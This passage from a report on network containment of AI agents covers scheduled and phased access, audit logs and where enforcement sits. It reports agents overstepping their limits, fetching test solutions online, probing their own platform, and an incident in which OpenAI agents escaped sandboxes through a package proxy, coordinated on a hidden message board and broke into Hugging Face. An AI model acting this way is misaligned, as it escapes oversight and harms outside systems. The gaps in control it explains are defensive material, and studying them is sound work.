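| Average number of blocks if the operator knows the schedule | 2 | 1 |

If the operator inspects the alternating network in an even step, no links across the boundary are open, so blocking all the open ones has no effect. A worm on machine 0 can still move to machine 1 in that step and to machine 3 in the next.

A block in this sense also stops useful traffic. A company that wants to keep its nightly transfers would examine the traffic instead, and the average number of blocks then indicates how much checking the links need. The company's three links need a total of half an hour of checking a day, compared with 72 hours if they were always open.

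### Formulas for a repeating schedule

Suppose a schedule repeats every T phases, with A links across the boundary always open and another R open together in just one phase per cycle.

An inspector sees A links in every one of the T phases, but sees the other R links in only one phase. An inspection in a random phase therefore has a (T − 1)/T chance of missing all R links. Permanent separation requires blocking all A + R links.

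The operator could also watch for w phases in a row, starting at a random point, and permanently block every link that opens across the boundary. Of the T possible starting points, w produce a watch that includes the phase with the R links, so the operator has a w/T chance of separating the two parts and is certain to separate them when w reaches T. The average number of blocks is A + R × w/T. An operator who watches half the cycle therefore blocks about half as many links on average as one who watches all of it, and separates the parts half the time, but can't tell whether a given watch succeeded.

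An operator who follows the schedule holds A + R blocks in one phase and A in the others, or A + R/T on average. This requires a correct clock. If the clock is k phases behind, and k is not a multiple of T, the operator blocks the R links k phases late and leaves them unblocked when they open. The operator does the same amount of blocking whether the clock is right or wrong.

For the company's middle link, dividing the day into ten-minute phases gives T = 144, with A = 0 and R = 1. A ten-minute watch at a random time has a 0.7 percent chance of catching the window, and an eight-hour watch has a 33 percent chance. But people don't inspect networks at random times, and an inspector who works from nine to five will never see a window at 2:00 a.m., however many days the inspection lasts.

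Takashita also considers an attacker who chooses the phase after the watch has ended. Against this attacker, any watch shorter than the full cycle gives no protection. If the attacker can reprogram the firewall, even watching for a full cycle shows only what the link did before the change.

The w/T result also depends on all R links opening in the same phase. If some links open in every phase, the operator has to watch the entire cycle, since any missed phase leaves a way across. Optical switches in some data centres work this way, connecting every pair of server racks directly once per cycle. Takashita simulated the switches' schedule, without real traffic, for 16,384 racks split into two halves. On average, 4,096 links between the halves were open at a time, out of about 67 million over the cycle. An operator who watched all but one of the 16,383 phases never contained the attack.

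In the same simulation, an infection reached 99 percent of the racks in 8,111 phases when the phases ran in the standard order and in 17 when they ran in a random order, although both cuts stayed the same. An operator who has counted the links across a boundary therefore still has to trace the time-respecting paths.

The operator also may not need to block every link across a boundary. If the aim is only to keep one machine from reaching another, and each link opens once, the fewest links to block equals the largest number of time-respecting paths that share no link, a result that *An Introduction to Temporal Graphs* (2015) credits to Berman. Finding the fewest single openings to cancel is quick if the operator wants to stop every route between the two machines. If the operator wants to stop only routes faster than some deadline, that number is hard even to approximate closely, according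 to *Novel Complexity Results for Temporal Separators with Deadlines* (2025).

### A network of 16,384 machines

In Takashita's main simulation, each machine has a 14-digit binary number, and two machines can connect if their numbers differ in exactly one digit. In each step, only the links for one digit are open, so every machine has a single open link, and it takes 14 steps to cycle through all the digits. The boundary runs between the machines whose first digit is 0 and those whose first digit is 1. All 8,192 links across it open in the same step, and in the other 13 steps an inspector sees none. Takashita also tested a version with a permanent ring through all the machines, which adds two always-open links across the boundary.

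With the ring, A = 2, R = 8,192 and T = 14. An inspector usually sees two links, but permanent separation takes 8,194 blocks, 4,097 times as many. An operator with the schedule and a correct clock needs 587 blocks on average, or 585 without the ring. If all the links for all 14 digits were permanently open, the operator would have to hold 8,192 blocks at all times, about 14 times as many as the rotating network needs when the schedule is known.

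Takashita thinks the two permanent links make the inspector worse off. An inspector who sees no links may suspect a faulty instrument, but one who sees two may block them and think the job is done. This is plausible, but the simulation didn't test it because it had no human inspectors.

The table shows the results for an operator who watches the version with the ring and then blocks what was open.

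| Steps watched | Average number of blocks | Chance of containment by the formula | Share of trials contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 616 | 7% | 8% |
| 2 | 1,026 | 14% | 12% |
| 4 | 2,869 | 29% | 35% |
| 7 | 4,508 | 50% | 55% |
| 14 | 8,194 | 100% | 100% |

The averages would fit 40 trials per row, and with so few trials, chance alone could produce differences of this size.

All the figures for blocks and containment follow from A, R and T by simple counting. Takashita acknowledges running the simulation before doing the counting, and notes that radio engineers worked out equivalent results decades ago for frequency-hopping transmitters. The agreement between the simulation and the counting shows that the program works correctly, but it isn't independent evidence about real networks.

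The same is true of some results on how fast an infection spreads. If every attempt succeeds, an infection on the rotating network reaches at least 99 percent of the machines in 14 steps, because by then the rotation has gone through every digit. With every link permanently open, it takes 11 steps. The simulation is more useful when attempts can fail. If each open link has a 25 percent chance per step of passing the infection on, it takes 68 steps on the rotating network and 12 on the permanently open one. The rotating network is slower because an infection that fails to cross a link must wait a full cycle to try that link again.

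Takashita also placed 2,048 monitoring devices on random links and counted how many routes passed at least one. On a plain ring, nearly all did. On the rotating network, 12 percent did, the same as when all the links were permanently open. An average route crosses seven links, each with about a 1.8 percent chance of having a device, so about 12 percent of routes pass one. The number of different links makes the traffic hard to monitor here, and rotation does not make it harder.

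### How far the simulation applies

Takashita lists a law school address, worked independently of any laboratory, and says nobody else has yet tried to find flaws in the argument. This matters little for the formulas, which anyone can check in a few lines. Whether real networks resemble the simulated one is a more serious question.

Takashita designed the rotating network in *Reaching Every Position Without Searching* (2026) as a substitute for attention, the part of a language model that relates each position in a text to the others. It wasn't modelled on a company's network. It was meant to reach everything with very few links open at once, so it is close to a worst case for an inspector.

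The factor of 4,097 also depends on where the boundary runs. Takashita always divides the network into the same halves, and all 8,192 scheduled links between them happen to open in the same step. To isolate one infected machine on the version without the ring, staff would have to block 14 links over the cycle, but only one is open at any step, so an inspection at one moment undercounts them by a factor of 14. In the software company, only one link crosses each boundary between neighbouring segments, and the operator can easily block it if they know it exists.

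Finally, the counts don't reflect each link's capacity. A link that carries 75 gigabytes in one nightly window counts the same as one that carries a single password. An operator worried about the theft of a large AI model also needs to know how much data each link can carry.

### Snapshots of ordinary networks

Takashita also looked for hidden links on the real internet, using two public records of its autonomous systems, which are networks each controlled by one organisation, such as an internet provider. One record has 733 daily snapshots from November 1997 to January 2000, and the other has 25 monthly snapshots from September 2024 to September 2026. Takashita picked groups of 50, 200 and 1,000 systems around random starting points and counted the links that led out of each group.

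In total, the older record contains 1.8 to 2.0 times as many different links as a typical snapshot, and the newer record contains 1.5 to 1.6 times as many. These figures include only systems that existed in the first snapshot. Counting systems that appeared later raises the older range to between 2.3 and 2.9, because the internet was growing quickly at the time.

One snapshot is therefore a fairly good guide to this network's lasting connections, even two years later. The comparison is less informative about brief openings, because the records are themselves snapshots. Even 733 daily snapshots of the software company's network, each taken at noon, would miss its nightly links. Takashita acknowledges that company and data-centre networks may change faster than the internet does.

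Commercial audit tools can also miss short-lived changes. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has a service that tracks changes to customers' cloud resources. By default, it records each change as it happens, but customers can choose daily recording, which costs less and produces fewer notifications. The service then keeps only the most recent state over 24 hours, and only if it differs from the last one recorded. A resource created and deleted within the day leaves no record. By the same logic, a firewall change made at 2:00 and reversed by 2:10 would also go unrecorded.

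AWS later acknowledged, in advice on choosing between the two modes, that daily recording misses such short-lived changes. Its firewall management service depends on continuous recording, according to its *RecordingMode* documentation. A company that switched to daily recording to save money may not have considered its scheduled links.

### When the clock is wrong

In the simulation, when the clock was correct, the operator who followed the schedule contained the attack every time. When the clock was one to 13 steps behind, containment failed every time. It worked again at 14 steps behind, which is a full cycle.

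The result is this extreme because the operator blocks the links for exactly one step. If the operator instead blocks all 8,192 links for three steps, starting one step before the expected opening, the clock can be one step fast or slow without anything getting across. Without the ring, the average number of blocks rises from 585 to about 1,755, which is less than a quarter of what permanent blocking requires.

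On real equipment, the firewall's clock matters as well as the operator's. Cisco's *time-range* command sets the hours during which a router applies a list of traffic rules. The router uses its own clock, so O'Reilly's *Time-Based ACLs* recommends synchronising it with the Network Time Protocol, which keeps machines' clocks in step. An attacker who can change the router's time can also change when the rules apply. Cisco calls the time on a machine a critical resource and strongly recommends the protocol's security features, which guard against the time being set wrongly, by accident or maliciously.

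Suppose the company examines traffic on its middle link from 2:00 to 2:10, but the monitoring system's clock is three minutes slow. The check starts three minutes late and misses the first 30 percent of the window. It may still catch a slow attack, but a worm like Slammer, which needs less than a millisecond, could get through before the check starts. Starting the check five minutes early and ending it five minutes late would allow for clock errors of up to five minutes, but would double the monitoring time. A device on the link that examines whatever arrives needs a clock only to label its records.

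### The air gap as a schedule

Takashita describes an air gap as a schedule with A = 0, meaning that no link is permanently open. R is the number of different channels by which people carry data across, and T is the time between transfers. Someone who checks for a network connection will correctly find none, but data still cross whenever staff plug in a drive.

All 17 sets of tools in ESET's count of known attacks on air-gapped systems crossed the air gap on USB drives, so an inspection of the network cables would have found nothing wrong. ESET later reported on another group, GoldenJackal. According to TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack*, the group also used USB drives to steal information from European governments' air-gapped systems on at least three occasions.

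An operator who follows this schedule checks each drive as it crosses and does nothing in between. This is easier than following a rotating network because staff carry the drives themselves and so know when each transfer happens. NIST's *Reducing the Cybersecurity Risks of Portable Storage Media in OT Environments* (2025), a guide for industrial control systems, recommends scanning drives before and after each use and setting up alerts for when someone inserts one. If staff scan a drive only after the isolated machine has read it, the scan may reveal an infection but can't prevent it.

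The comparison has limits, and Takashita made no measurements at an air gap. Drives rarely cross at fixed intervals, so the w/T formula doesn't apply to a site where staff bring them in as needed. R also includes unlisted channels, such as a contractor's laptop. Checking every approved drive doesn't stop unapproved ones, which is a reason to disable spare USB ports, as NIST also recommends.

### What an audit should record

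The timetable lists when the operator intended a scheduled link to be open, so an audit has to establish when it was actually open, what crossed it and whether anything bypassed it.

| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| Every opening and closing, with the exact time, from the device that enforces the schedule | An occasional inspection will probably miss a ten-minute window |
| Every change to the timetable or firewall rules, including temporary ones, and who made it | One postponed window can open a new route |
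| The error of each clock, measured against a trusted source | A check can miss the window if the clocks disagree |
| The sender, recipient, contents and size of each transfer | The number of links doesn't show how much crossed them |
| The start, end and result of every reset | A failed reset may leave something waiting for the next opening |
| Every drive that crosses by hand, with its serial number, the user, the date and time, and the scan result | A drive can bypass the link entirely |

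The records need to cover every link on a possible route, because staff can't work out the order of openings from one firewall's log. They also need to be continuous. One full cycle is enough to learn a regular timetable, but an unplanned opening can happen in any later cycle. If part of a log is missing, the auditor should assume that the link was open during the gap. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to faults that spread between agents, and counts a fault as contained only once the logs from all the sites involved confirm it.

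Staff can test the firewall by trying to send something harmless across it outside the window. One attempt a day at a random time has a 0.7 percent chance of catching an unplanned ten-minute opening. An attempt every ten minutes would catch it, but would probably miss a one-second opening, which is long enough for a small worm to get through. The firewall's log is therefore better evidence, provided nothing in either segment can alter it the way Guan and colleagues' worm could alter its own logs.

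## Giving an agent network access only in certain phases of its work

The software company's timetable opens each link at a fixed time, whatever the agent is doing. Developers of coding agents more often tie network access to the agent's progress through a job. A typical job begins with a set-up phase, in which ordinary programs download the code and install packages. The agent then writes and runs code in a working phase, with little or no network access. Some jobs end with a grading or publishing phase that has its own rules.

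### Set-up, work and grading

Suppose a developer asks the company's agent to fix a fault in the billing software. A job controller, which runs outside the sandbox, creates a new sandbox and connects it to the package mirror. A set-up script copies in the billing code and installs the packages it needs, which takes four minutes. The controller then closes the connection and starts the agent, which works offline for an hour. When the agent finishes, the controller stops it, tests the new code and sends the code to the mirror if it passes.

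The length of the set-up window matters much less than that of a nightly window, because the agent isn't running while the link is open during set-up.

Phased network access also prevents a dangerous combination. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) lists its three parts as untrusted input, access to sensitive data or powerful commands, and the ability to communicate with the outside or change things there. Removing any one of them from a session limits the damage a successful prompt injection can do. In the working phase, the agent may read both planted instructions and the company's private code, but it can't send the code anywhere.

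The set-up phase needs an allowlist too, even though the agent isn't running then, because a package can still carry a worm such as Shai-Hulud.

Grading tests run code that the agent has just written, so if the sandbox is online during the tests, that code can use the connection even after the agent has stopped. The controller can prevent this by downloading everything the tests need and closing the connection before running them. For publishing, a separate program can copy out the finished files and upload them while the sandbox stays offline.

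### Changing the policy between phases

Going from set-up to work takes six steps, in this order:

1. Install the new network policy outside the agent's control.
2. Close every connection that dates from the old policy.
3. Withdraw the credentials that set-up used.
4. Stop any programs that set-up left running.
5. Confirm that the new policy is in force.
6. Start the agent.

The controller sends the new rules to a proxy or firewall outside the sandbox. If it doesn't send them, the agent keeps the access allowed during set-up, which may be the whole internet. If it stores the rules in a file inside the sandbox, the agent can edit them, much as Guan and colleagues' worm edited its list of forbidden addresses.

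A new rule doesn't necessarily affect connections that the firewall has already recorded, so a download or tunnel that began during set-up may continue for hours after the new policy forbids it. The controller has to close these connections after it installs the new policy. If it closes them first, a program that retries every second will reconnect under the old rules.

Set-up often needs a password or an access token, for instance to fetch the company's private packages. An agent that finds the token can use it the next time a link to that service opens. Deleting the token from the sandbox's settings may not be enough, because an installer may have saved a copy in a log or configuration file. Cancelling the token at the service that issued it is safer, and using one that never enters the sandbox is safer still. Anthropic offers this in the cloud version of its coding agent, Claude Code,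 where a proxy can add a user's key to each request after it leaves the agent's machine. Keys stored as ordinary settings are less secure, since any command the agent runs can read them. If the user deletes one, a running session keeps the old value until its machine next resumes from a pause or restarts.

The set-up script may also leave programs running in the background. Some are useful, such as a database that the tests need, but others may still hold the token in memory or try to reconnect in a later phase. The most dangerous are programs that the new policy doesn't cover, because the agent can use them to fetch things. The controller can stop all background programs by saving the sandbox's files, shutting the sandbox down and starting a new one from those files, although saved files and scheduled tasks can start programs again later.

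The fifth step is necessary because controls can fail without anyone noticing. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course et al., 2026) describes a case from the training of an AI model. A tool that should have restricted the programs under test couldn't run in their sandboxes, so the grading software silently ran the programs without it. One of them, supposedly a Rust server, just started a Python server. That tool restricted programs rather than network traffic, but a firewall rule can fail in the same way.

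To confirm the policy, the controller can read the active rules from the proxy and try to connect to two destinations from the sandbox, one forbidden and one permitted. If it tried only the forbidden one, a broken network would look like a working policy. It should check the results in the proxy's log, since set-up may have installed altered tools in the sandbox.

According to Anthropic, a change to Claude Code's network access reaches running sessions within about a minute. An agent that starts work before the change arrives still has its old access, and at 1 gigabit per second it could move 7.5 gigabytes in a minute. A user who tightens the setting mid-task should therefore wait before giving the next instruction.

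When a later phase has more access than the working phase, the controller has to stop the agent and all its programs before it installs the new policy. Otherwise they can use the extra access themselves.

### Avalon-M1 and Beam

Two technical reports from November 2026 describe network controls for agents in training. Developers train these agents with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, software scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Many of the tasks come from public software projects, so the real solution is often online.

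Zarov and colleagues trained Avalon-M1-Mini, a model that can work as a team of up to nine agents, in 147 environments and found that its agents were looking up solutions online. In one set of programming tasks, they removed the solution from the project's history inside the sandbox, but in a later audit, agents had still fetched the project or the fix from GitHub in 24 of 66 sessions. Those 24 sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest. In another set of tasks, downloads accounted for 11 of the 19 perfect scores.

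The researchers switched off network access where they could, but some tasks needed it during set-up to copy projects and install packages. They therefore gave each sandbox its own network policy, which tightens after set-up and before the agent's first command. The instruction that changes the policy doesn't return until the new rules are in force and every old connection has closed, including those still waiting for a reply. Grading can use another policy, and the hidden tests are added to the sandbox only then.

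Each policy is an ordered list of rules that allow or deny requests by host (the server's name), path (the part of the web address after the host) and method (the type of request, such as GET for reading a page or POST for sending data). Ready-made rules for common package registries come next, followed by a default for everything else. The proxy decrypts the connection and checks every request. When it refuses one, it returns an error with the reason, so the agent's tools fail at once instead of waiting. The proxy also has an audit mode, which logs what a policy would refuse without blocking anything. This presumably helps staff find out what a task needs, but a policy left in audit mode gives no protection.

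The proxy has to check paths because a permitted registry can also supply the answer. The public server for Go packages provides any later version of a project, including the one with the fix. Copies of the project under other owners' names carry the same versions. For these tasks, the researchers put rules denying the project and its copies ahead of those allowing Go packages.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes controls for a much larger training run, with over 100 million attempts at tasks in four weeks, or about 41 a second. At that rate, even harmless package installations could overload a public registry. Reflection's reasons for restricting access include preventing harm to outside systems and preventing cheating.

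Each Beam sandbox has its own component that examines the sandbox's packets and forwards only permitted traffic. The component can redirect package requests to internal mirrors or to chosen snapshots, copies of a registry from a particular time. A snapshot taken before a fix was published won't include that fix. Permitted traffic then passes through a shared service that caches frequently used downloads and logs each sandbox's requests. Some of this traffic still reaches outside services.

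A program normally accepts an encrypted connection only if the other end presents a certificate it trusts, so Reflection had to make the sandboxes trust its own certificates in order to inspect encrypted traffic. Programs that keep their own lists of trusted certificates need extra work, and those that insist on one particular certificate don't work with inspection at all.

Reflection also reduced the need for network access. Some tasks require several additional software packages, called container images, which a sandbox would normally download. Reflection supplies them as read-only files from the host machine, so the sandbox can get them without a connection or a password.

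Reflection's description of its network controls doesn't mention changing the policy during a task, so Avalon-M1 is the clearer example of phase-based access. Zarov and colleagues also report that agents in 25 environments probed the platform itself, for instance by trying to stop the program that runs their commands. These attempts ended the agents' own sessions, and the researchers found no case in which an agent obtained credentials. They don't report how many forbidden downloads got through after they introduced the policies, so it is unclear how much cheating the policies prevented.

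### What coding agents allow by default

The table shows the default network access of three commercial coding agents, as their vendors described it between May and November 2026.

| Coding agent | During set-up | While the agent works |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Codex, in the cloud | Full internet access | None |
| OpenAI's Codex, on the user's computer | No separate phase | None unless the user approves |
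| Anthropic's Claude Code, in the cloud | No separate setting | Package registries and other listed domains |
| GitHub's Copilot cloud agent | The firewall doesn't apply | Package sources and the hosts Copilot needs to work with GitHub |

Codex in the cloud follows the phase pattern most closely. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* states that passwords and other secrets are available only during set-up and that Codex removes them before the agent starts. The agent therefore can't leak them unless the set-up script has saved a copy. But set-up also has full internet access, so a malicious package could steal the secrets during that phase.

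Users can also give the agent access while it works, and can limit that access to certain domains and read-only requests. The preset list in OpenAI's *Agent internet access* has about 70 domains, including github.com and google.com, so an agent using it can still reach a large part of the public internet. Codex can also reuse a prepared environment from an earlier task. According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, all users of an environment in a business account share the saved copy, so a malicious package in that copy could affect all of them.

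An agent running on the user's computer without network access can still search the web. By default, Codex's search tool reads from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. This reduces the agent's exposure to planted instructions, but OpenAI still advises users not to trust the results.

In Claude Code, three kinds of traffic bypass the list of permitted domains. Requests to GitHub go through their own proxy, and requests to connected services travel through Anthropic's servers. The third kind is any request to a site for which the user has stored a key in the proxy. Anthropic notes that sessions can reach such a site even if the chosen access level would otherwise forbid it, so a user who stores a key to keep it from the agent also gives the agent access to that site.

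Copilot's firewall covers only programs that the agent starts through its command line. It doesn't cover set-up steps or MCP servers, which are programs that give an agent extra tools. The agent might therefore be able to get round the firewall through a program left running after set-up. GitHub warns that sophisticated attacks may bypass the firewall and that users shouldn't treat it as a comprehensive security solution. When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to its proposed code changes that shows the reviewer the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it.

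### Clock, phase or approval

A link can open at a set time, in a set phase of work, or after a person approves a single request. A timetable is the easiest to audit because the operator knows every window in advance, and it suits regular transfers such as backups. It works poorly for an agent, which may need a package at 10 a.m., when the link is closed. When the link opens at 1 a.m., any running agent can use it, whether or not its task requires a connection.

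Phased access gives each agent the network only when its job needs it, but the total open time grows with the number of jobs. If the company runs 200 jobs a day and each needs four minutes of set-up, set-up takes 800 minutes in total. Suppose the jobs start at random times and share one link that opens whenever any of them is in set-up. The link is then open about 43 percent of the time, and agents already at work on other jobs can use it. A separate policy for each sandbox, as in Avalon-M1 and Beam, prevents one job's set-up from opening the network to the others.

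The controller also has to decide when a phase begins, rather than leaving that to the agent. If the agent can send a job back to set-up because a package is missing, it can open the link at any time. An agent that reports its work as finished influences when publishing starts, so the publishing policy has to be safe whenever that happens.

Human approval suits connection requests that nobody foresaw, because a person can judge whether the destination fits the task. Rules based only on time or phase don't include this check. But approval takes time and attention, and NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns that developers who have to approve many actions may start approving them without reading them.

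NVIDIA warns against reusing earlier approvals to reduce the number of prompts: "Allow-once / run-many is not an adequate control." Suppose a developer lets the agent download a library from a code-hosting site, and the tool saves that approval for everything the agent later does there. An hour later, the agent reads a planted instruction and uploads the company's source code to the same site. The tool allows the upload without a new prompt, although the developer approved only a download. NVIDIA therefore recommends requiring a new approval for every action that would otherwise break the sandbox's rules.

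Asking every time makes the fatigue worse unless such actions are rare. To keep them rare, NVIDIA suggests a narrow allowlist for routine traffic and a company-wide list of forbidden destinations that individual users can't override. An allowlist entry is also a reusable permission, but whoever writes it can consider all its uses beforehand and limit it to, say, reading from a single project.

Codex users can instead send approval requests to a second AI agent. According to OpenAI, this agent checks for data theft, attempts to find passwords, lasting changes that weaken security, and destructive actions. If the review fails or takes too long, the action doesn't run. The second agent doesn't get tired, but it is also a language model, so an attacker who has misled the first agent may be able to use it to mislead the second.

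The triggers can also be combined. In Podala Narasimha's design, sandboxes normally have no outside access. If a task requires the internet, its traffic goes through a proxy that inspects it, and the request triggers an approval.

### Where the enforcement sits

None of these triggers works if the agent can change the rules. Controls can be placed in the agent's instructions, in the program that runs the agent, in the operating system or on a separate machine. Instructions are the weakest, since later text can override them. The program that runs the agent can check each command before starting it but, as NVIDIA notes, can't monitor or control what the command does afterwards. For example, a permitted script might start another program that opens a connection. The operating system can restrict every program in the sandbox, however it started.

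Operating-system controls work only if the agent can't administer the system that enforces them. In Avalon-M1's sandboxes, the agents have administrator rights with some limits, and can replace almost any file, including the program that runs their commands. Zarov and colleagues therefore "trust nothing inside the sandbox". They keep the network rules in the proxy outside the sandbox and in Kubernetes, which runs the sandboxes across many machines. They also decided against uploading their own program to check the sandbox's tools, because an agent could interfere with the command line that runs it.

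Settings files need similar protection. An agent's settings can specify programs that start automatically, often outside the sandbox. NVIDIA says operators should block every change an agent tries to make to these files, without letting users approve exceptions. Codex makes its settings folder within a project read-only for the agent.

Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, make a general case for enforcement in the network. They draw on the end-to-end argument, a long-standing principle that a function belongs at the ends of a connection if only the ends can perform it completely. They conclude that this principle, which engineers often take as a reason to keep networks simple, favours putting the control in the network when one of the ends is an agent. A manipulated agent can't be relied on to stop its own leaks, whereas a control point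 outside it can see every outbound request, provided that all traffic passes through that point.

In one design, an agent has no network access by default. For each task, it receives permissions that specify a destination, a type of data and a purpose. The operator can revoke these permissions. A program called a sidecar runs alongside each agent and checks every request. It can allow the request, remove sensitive parts, refuse it or refer it to a person. The sidecar gets its rules from a central service that the agent can't reach.

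Fixed rules can block an unapproved site but can't detect when the agent sends too much information to an approved one. Medical details may be appropriate for a health app, for instance, but not for a restaurant booking service. The sidecar therefore has a second component that assesses requests in context. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could corrupt this component's decisions by manipulating the information the agent supplies. They criticise other defences for partly the same weakness, although here the fixed rules still apply if the second component makes a mistake. They also consider incoming traffic much harder to check than outgoing traffic, because a malicious sender can hide or fake the information the check needs. They offer the design as a starting point for research and haven't tested it. Podala Narasimha reports no measurements either.

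Rules based on domain names are vulnerable because the control has to look up the numerical address behind each name, and an attacker who owns the domain can change that address between the check and the connection. According to OpenAI, Codex's safeguard reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. OpenAI advises users who expect such attacks to add controls at a lower level of the network.

An agent that manages a company's servers is harder to contain because changing network rules may be part of its job. In Podala Narasimha's design, such an agent has no direct connection to the server that controls Kubernetes and must send its requests through a gateway. The control server also has rules that forbid the agent to change certain software in the parts of the system that hold the control programs and the agents. These rules apply even if the agent uses a stolen access token to bypass the gateway.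 A network policy can't replace them because it determines whether a request reaches the control server, not what the server does with it.

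## What an agent can reach through the services it is allowed to use

A network policy determines which servers an agent's machine can contact, but those servers can contact other systems. An agent's direct reach is everything its machine can contact. Its indirect reach is everything else it can contact or change through those servers. Premise 4 requires the operator to know both, but an allowlist shows only the direct reach.

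### Treating a service's connections as the agent's own

Operators want agents to have some indirect reach through these services. A package mirror, for instance, may fetch a package from the public registry when someone first asks for it. Other indirect reach comes from functions the operator overlooked, such as a mirror's upload feature. If a security flaw lets an agent take control of a service, the agent gains all the service's connections and any passwords stored on it.

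An operator can work out the worst case by assuming that every permitted service fails:

1. List the destinations that the agent's policy permits.
2. For each one, add every system it can connect to, including those that need a password stored on it.
3. Treat each new system as if the agent controlled it too, and repeat the second step until the list stops growing.

The list of what an agent can reach will often include the whole internet, since a single service with an unrestricted connection is enough. The agent won't necessarily get there, but the operator can use the list to see which services must withstand attack. Suppose an agent may use ten services, each with its own internet connection and a 2 percent chance per year of being compromised, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is compromised in a year is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18 percent. If only two of the ten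 need an internet connection and the operator disconnects the other eight from the internet, the chance that the agent gets online this way drops to about 4 percent.

In the software company's network, the agent's workspace connects only to the package mirror, for ten minutes a night. Suppose the mirror also has a permanent internet link for fetching new packages. The agent can still directly reach only the mirror. But if it takes control of the mirror on Monday night and leaves a program there, the program can use the internet during the 23 hours and 50 minutes when the workspace is disconnected. On Tuesday night, the agent can collect the results and leave new instructions.

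Once the agent has taken over the mirror, the window no longer limits how long it can act on the internet, only how often it can change its plans. The window also does less to limit data theft, because the agent can move 75 gigabytes into the mirror in ten minutes and the mirror can send them on slowly over the following day. The agent needs to succeed only once in taking over the mirror, though the schedule still slows the takeover by leaving it only ten minutes a night to attack.

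A shared service also connects agents to one another. If 1,200 sandboxes have no direct links between them but can all read and write files on the same mirror, any agent can leave a message for any other. That makes 719,400 pairs of agents that can communicate through connections that don't appear in the network policy.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can find and exploit security flaws. To measure the models' full abilities, it had switched off the filters that normally block such work. The agents ran in sandboxes with no direct internet access. According to OpenAI (2026), they could use the network only to install packages through an internally hosted proxy, which also stored copies of them. The proxy was JFrog's Artifactory. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that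 Artifactory had its own internet access so that it could download packages. This made it much like the software company's mirror with a permanent internet link.

The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's August technical report. Some of the earlier events happened during training rather than in ExploitGym.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note in the package service asking other agents for a missing file |
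| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service, and an internal team notices unauthorised access around this time |
| 26–27 June | Agents gain administrator control of the service. Staff trace an alert to the test but let it continue |
| 4–7 July | The agents' heavy use crashes the service. Staff discover the takeover, rebuild the service and resume testing |
| 8 July | Agents get online through the rebuilt service and set up a new message board |
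| 10 July | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face access credentials that users had exposed on the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19–21 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents' activity. It informs Hugging Face on 20 July and the public a day later |

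On 9 July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine that contained its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet from there. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked this direct connection. The agent then exploited flaws in the package service, which made the connection for it.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), is the best independent account of the agents' behaviour. Two of them work at METR and the third is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI and had access to over a thousand unredacted transcripts, though OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published. They did not examine the earlier training incidents or OpenAI's planned fixes.

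OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them used the new message board between 8 and 13 July, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents divided the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. A few refused to take part after reading what the others were doing.

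The agents created the first message board in May without exploiting a security flaw. OpenAI had given them a shared password so they could install packages, and the same password let them write files to the service.

Most of the tasks the agents discussed on the board may have been impossible. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93 percent of the tasks discussed. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

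In July, OpenAI said the agents had broken into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. The agents could already produce the required answers, but they expected the scorer to also check whether they had obtained them in the intended way. OpenAI later said that its version made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

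OpenAI reports that the agents ran commands on 41 of the machines that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. They also used exposed passwords to enter four accounts at other online services. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control of a research cluster at OpenAI.

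The damage to Hugging Face's customers seems to have been limited. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. The company later said that the only customer content accessed was five datasets apparently connected with ExploitGym or a related test, according to an account quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

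Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. OpenAI stopped the test on 20 July and initially blocked all outbound traffic from its research sandboxes. It also removed the package service from that environment. Five days later, it stopped all training and use of the internal research model that had driven most of the attack.

### A badly built sandbox or a very capable agent

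There is a lot of evidence for blaming the incident on poor security at OpenAI. Many sandboxes shared one password to a service with internet access. A team saw agents getting online in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't recognise the significance of the message board. On 27 June, responders knew that agents were using the package service to communicate and to reach other systems, and still decided to let the test continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises OpenAI's own report as showing that the company missed and failed to act on several warnings.

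OpenAI also had a system that monitors agents' written reasoning for misconduct, but didn't run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the system's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

The alternative explanation is that agents this capable may get through any service they are allowed to use, even in a well-run sandbox. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox, and that the agents found previously unknown flaws. Willison (2026) notes that the release notes for a later version of Artifactory list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. The agents also got through the rebuilt service, reaching an outside site less than 47 hours after it came online.

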